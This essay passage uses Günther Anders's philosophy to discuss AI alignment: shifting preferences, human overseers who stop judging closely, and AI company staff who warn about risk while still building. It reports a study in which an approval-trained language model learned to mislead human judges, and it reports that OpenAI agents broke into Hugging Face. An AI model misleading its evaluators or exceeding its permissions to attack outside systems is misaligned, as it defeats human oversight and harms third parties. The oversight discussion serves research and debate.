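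An invented case shows why the problem is hard. A benefits office tries two programs, one that sets out each applicant's circumstances for the clerk to weigh and one that gives each applicant a score. Initially, the clerks rate the first program 7 out of 10 and the scoring program 4. After a year, clerks who used the scoring program have come to think that good decisions are quick and consistent, and they rate it 9. Clerks who used the first program still rate it 7. A developer who relies on the later ratings will build more scoring programs, while one who relies on the initial ratings will build more programs like the first.

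Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this choice formally in "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024). They compared eight definitions of alignment, which differ in whether the system should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination. Each definition either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious.

Anders doesn't solve this either. The clerks may have lost their sense of what an applicant deserves, or they may have learned that consistency is a kind of fairness. *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* (Löhr, 2026) gives the example of the mechanical ventilator, which challenged the concept of death. Once a machine could keep a body breathing, doctors had to decide whether a patient whose brain had stopped working was still alive. Few people would call their new definition of death a corruption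 of values. To tell good changes from bad, Anders would need a standard that does not itself change, and he denied that human beings have a fixed nature to supply one.

Anders adds a doubt about the values people hold before AI affects them. Dai worries about what AI will do to human values, but relying on the clerks' first opinions assumes that those opinions were still their own. On Anders's account, the clerks had already spent years working with forms, targets and punch cards. According to Political Theology's essay on technological totalitarianism, he used the word *mit-maschinell*, "co-machinistic", for people who have become part of the machinery and now measure themselves by speed, scale and efficiency. Developers could make some use of this idea by comparing ratings from people with different histories, such as nurses who have always worked with scheduling software and nurses who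 never have. A large difference would show that the ratings depend on the software, but not which nurses to follow.

"Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" (2024), Hua Shen and colleagues' review of more than 400 papers, proposes that alignment should include people adjusting to AI as well as AI adjusting to people. Anders would have been suspicious of asking people to adjust. Much of what Shen and colleagues mean is harmless, though, such as learning how AI works and how to question its answers. Learning to criticise a machine doesn't make a person more like one. Adaptation is more worrying when people stop asking for anything that the machine can't do. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Resilience in the AI era takes two forms* (2026) similarly warns that too much coping can erode people's moral clarity and their readiness to act.

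### Judges who stop judging

Elke Schwarz is a political theorist who writes about military technology. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, she draws on Anders to argue that people must exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for moral responsibility "does not atrophy". Like an unused muscle, the ability to make hard decisions will weaken in someone who lets a machine make them, and eventually so will the ability to notice that a decision was hard. In the essay on technological totalitarianism, relating to our own actions and taking responsibility for them are the capacities that come to seem "archaic".

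This is different from the loss of skill that researchers have looked for in doctors who use polyp detectors. A doctor who overlooks a polyp has made a mistake that a colleague could point out. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, discusses judgements that are harder to check, made by teachers who use language models to grade students' work and public officials who use them to choose which contracts to terminate. How much of the judgement they pass on can be seen in their prompts. "Which of these contracts mention travel?" passes on little, but a user who asks "Which of these contracts are wasteful?" has handed over nearly all of it, including what counts as waste. Mühlhoff thinks people may use language models as tools so long as they know the material, judge independently and can justify the result, but that delegation may otherwise become "moral abdication".

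Alignment researchers have a strong interest in human inadequacy because many of their plans depend on people supervising systems more capable than themselves, which they call scalable oversight. In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they had not read. When two AI debaters who had the text argued for opposite answers, the human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, is less encouraging. After training on human approval, a model became better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

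Both experiments test what a judge can do with a given kind of help, while Schwarz worries about what happens to the judge over the years. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who reads every file catches 30 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better system then replaces it and gets only 30 wrong. The reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, stops reading closely and catches only 6. Now 24 errors get through, so the office makes more mistakes with the better system. This happens only if the reviewer misses more than two-thirds of the new system's errors, but experienced radiologists given a misleading AI suggestion did badly enough to suggest that it could.

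Engineers have a remedy for the attention part of this problem, and it is more useful than anything Anders proposed. Airport software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows their managers how many weapons they miss. An office could likewise add known errors to the work a reviewer checks.

The remedy works only if someone knows the right answer. Khan's questions had one, and so does an X-ray with a fake gun in it. But the question of whether an office should be cutting off people's benefits at all has no known answer, so nobody can test reviewers on it by inserting an error. Schwarz adds something here, because oversight researchers mostly study whether people can tell that an output is wrong, and much less often whether people who approve outputs all day keep asking what the work is for.

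Her claim is still a hypothesis, and it is easy to overstate, because a program that handles routine cases might leave officials more time for difficult ones. Researchers could test it by assigning some officials to work with AI for a year and others to work without it. Everyone would then work without AI on cases where the rules lead to a cruel result, and the researchers would count how many officials object. If the two groups object equally often, the comparison with a muscle is wrong. If the AI group objects less, people who plan to rely on human oversight will also have to plan for the overseers' decline.

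### Warning while building

In Compact, Robert Bellafiore uses Anders to explain why staff at AI companies keep building machines that they say may destroy humanity. He writes that most observers find this absurd, but that Anders would not have been surprised. In Anders's terms, the staff know the danger and can state it accurately, but do not feel it. A better explanation may be that they feel the danger and can't stop.

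The best evidence so far is a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprints the full text. The signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and see a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone at once, but don't ask anyone to slow down now.

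The statement is very calm for a warning about losing control of the world's most powerful machines. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, objected to its opening sentence, that AI could bring a dramatically better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He wrote that engineers who thought their bridge might collapse would not begin with how much it could improve the commute. According to thezvi, the drafters kept the wording mild so that more people would sign. This is a simpler explanation than numbness, which a reader of Anders might see in the statement's calm.

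Some signatories were less restrained. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 public comments. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called what the industry is doing "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Others, such as Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, were less alarmed. He said that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it "seems prudent" to be able to slow down. People who write comments are probably more worried than those who only sign, and most staff did neither. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's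 signed.

So at least some builders are afraid, but fear for oneself and one's children is not the feeling Anders thought people lacked. He wrote in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." A frightened person may be no better than a calm one at feeling something proportionate to a hundred thousand deaths.

Critics of the statement often doubt the signatories' sincerity and suspect them of advertising their products or seeking regulation that would hurt smaller rivals. O'Callahan (2026), who signed it as an engineer at Google, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. He suspects that the critics are partly afraid, because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. "Well, we do and it is disturbing," he writes. If he is right, apocalypse blindness affects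 the statement's audience more than its signatories. But his evidence covers only people he knows, and a sincere employee may still work for a company with other motives.

The signatories mostly blame competition. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Lawmakers behind three state AI laws also concluded, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that probably only coordinated pacing could prevent a catastrophe.

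Some of the comments instead suggest a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter would rather help catch a stag than catch a hare alone, but only if the others help too. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the companies, and in China and the United States, sees that everyone else also wants to slow down. That knowledge could lead players to cooperate in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still defect. If the signatories have described their wishes correctly, publishing a list of their names makes sense, and the Promethean gap isn't needed to explain why they are still at work.

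But if staff believed that slowing down by themselves would reduce the chance of everyone's death by a single percentage point, that would save about eighty million lives on average, which no market share could outweigh. Competition therefore excuses them only if slowing down alone would achieve nothing or would hand the lead to someone more reckless. That may be true, but it is also convenient to believe when, as Axios reports, about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Toscano thinks Anders's idea of the gap needs a theory of capital beside it, and such a theory explains a good deal here. Other signatories expect things to go well. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely, and someone who believes that can keep building without any failure of feeling.

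Competition started the Manhattan Project, but most of its scientists kept working after the competition ended. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left, and he is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled that the colleagues he asked most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. Some hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Their decision to stay supports Anders's view that makers seldom take responsibility for the whole of what they help make, though curiosity and ambition explain the decision at least as well as numbness does.

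Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is perhaps the best example in support of Anders. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and his company went on building larger models. According to Axios, he later said that the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. A small, nearby event apparently moved him more than the possible death of everyone. But the attack also gave him new evidence about what his models would do, and a problem with the police, since Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. Either could have led to the pause even if his feelings had not changed.

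### An old observation with two remedies

Anders was not alone in observing that feeling does not grow with the number of victims, and the observation is well established. *Reflections in Mid-Winter*, a note on the hydrogen bomb in *Dissent*, opens with the sentence "Imagination always lags behind intellect." Psychologists later measured the effect. For "Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life" (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people to judge a clean-water plan that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People thought the plan more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

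Writers on AI risk have long known this research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about AI risk at length, discussed it in "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" (2008), where he wrote that no brain can "feel emotion a thousand times as strong as the grief of one funeral". Anders had made the same point, so alignment writers have not missed this part of human inadequacy.

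Soares and Anders disagree about what to do when people can't feel the scale of a harm. In "On Caring" (2014), Soares argued that people should stop waiting for a feeling that will never come. He can't feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, so he multiplies and acts on the result. Anders distrusted this kind of calculation. In his account, planners can calmly calculate the deaths of millions because they feel nothing, and the calculation also helps them avoid facing what they are planning. He wanted people to expand their capacity to feel.

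Arithmetic and trained compassion each make up for a weakness in the other. The people who planned nuclear wars were very good at arithmetic, so that skill doesn't guarantee restraint. But in the refugee camp example, people who relied on feeling chose wrongly, and arithmetic would have corrected them. Training their compassion on the smaller camp might have made them favor it even more.

Anders's exercises are also hard to picture. Political Theology's essay on the soul compares them with the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. Ignatius gave very exact instructions, such as to spend an hour imagining hell with each sense in turn, first seeing the fire, then hearing the cries, then smelling the smoke. Anders's essay on the bomb has a section on developing moral imagination and an appendix on the plasticity of feelings, but he left nothing like a programme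 that a company could schedule.

His fable "The View from the Tower", which Schraube quotes, explains why people might refuse to take part. Mrs Glü looks down from a high observation tower and sees a toy-sized lorry run over a tiny figure in her son's coat. She won't let anyone help her down the stairs, because "Down there I would despair!" She knows what has happened, but she protects herself by staying where her son looks like a toy.

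*The Fate of the Earth* (Jonathan Schell, 1982) made a careful case for imagining nuclear war. Schell described its effects in detail because he thought that this knowledge could not protect anyone by itself, but that nobody could begin to take protective measures without it. The television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, soon provided a rough test of how such depictions affect people. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. President Ronald Reagan saw it early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Opponents of his weapons programme had hoped he would reach a different conclusion. Polls found that the film barely changed the public's views on nuclear policy.

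The film therefore supports the first half of Schell's claim better than the second. People can imagine a catastrophe vividly and still conclude that it supports whatever policy they already favoured. Vividness can also mislead people about probability. Yudkowsky discusses in the same article how a detailed story seems more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Someone who has spent a week imagining one kind of AI disaster may neglect the others.

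AI risk writers have developed a more definite method than Anders did. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional AI company month by month. They prepared it partly with tabletop exercises, in which people play company heads, governments and the AI systems themselves and make decisions under pressure. These exercises are meant mainly to improve forecasts, but they might also do what Anders wanted and help people feel the scale of a catastrophe. Researchers could test this with staff who give the same probability of catastrophe, by having some spend a day working through what it would mean in their own town while the rest read the statistics. If the first group then behaves differently without changing its estimate, feeling was what had been missing. If only the estimates change, the exercise has merely informed them, and if nothing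 changes, it is probably worthless as a remedy.

Schraube asks who is supposed to do the imagining. He complains that Anders concentrates on machines and rarely dwells on the people who use them, and does not really present even the pachinko player's own perspective. Filk (2026), in *The Obsolescence of Enlightenment?*, uses Anders's ideas to argue that lessons in media literacy systematically fail against extremists on social media, because even well-taught pupils cannot overcome opaque algorithms, emotional manipulation and divided responsibility. Moral exercises may fail in an AI company for a similar reason, since an engineer who has done them still has the same manager, deadline and share options.

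### What better people could not fix

An alignment researcher can accept all of Anders's complaints and still reply that they concern a different problem. If everyone at an AI company felt the danger as deeply as he wanted, the engineers would still not know what their training had produced. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, and more compassion among the staff would not have stopped the agents. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in his comment on the July statement that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it "will keep behaving well when it matters". Such a test will have to come from people who understand how the models work, and Anders offers them no technical help.

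This reply is decisive against anyone who offers moral imagination as a substitute for technical work. Anders could hardly have solved the technical problem, because he did not know it; his machines had no aims that could go wrong. He was concerned with an earlier decision. Someone has to decide whether to train a system when nobody can perform Dotiwalla's test, and whether to release it when the test has been inconclusive. These people can learn from technical alignment research how uncertain they are, but the research can't make them care enough to wait. Most alignment researchers would say that is the job of governments and company boards. They would be right about who does what, but Anders feared this kind of division of labour.

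Caring more would not necessarily make AI researchers wait. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could picture an atomic bomb more vividly than almost anyone alive, and he pictured it in Hitler's hands. He persuaded Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt, which helped start the American programme. An AI researcher who vividly imagines a hostile government with superhuman AI may work faster for the same reason.

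In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard was imagining what the bomb would do to Japanese cities. He organised a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. About seventy of his colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed the petition, but it never reached Truman. Szilard had the moral imagination that Anders later called for and was one of the few people who understood the physics, but by then the decision belonged to others. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include people who run the companies, so they have more power than he did. They could use some of it before governments build the tools the signatories have asked for, for instance by publishing in advance which test results would make them stop.
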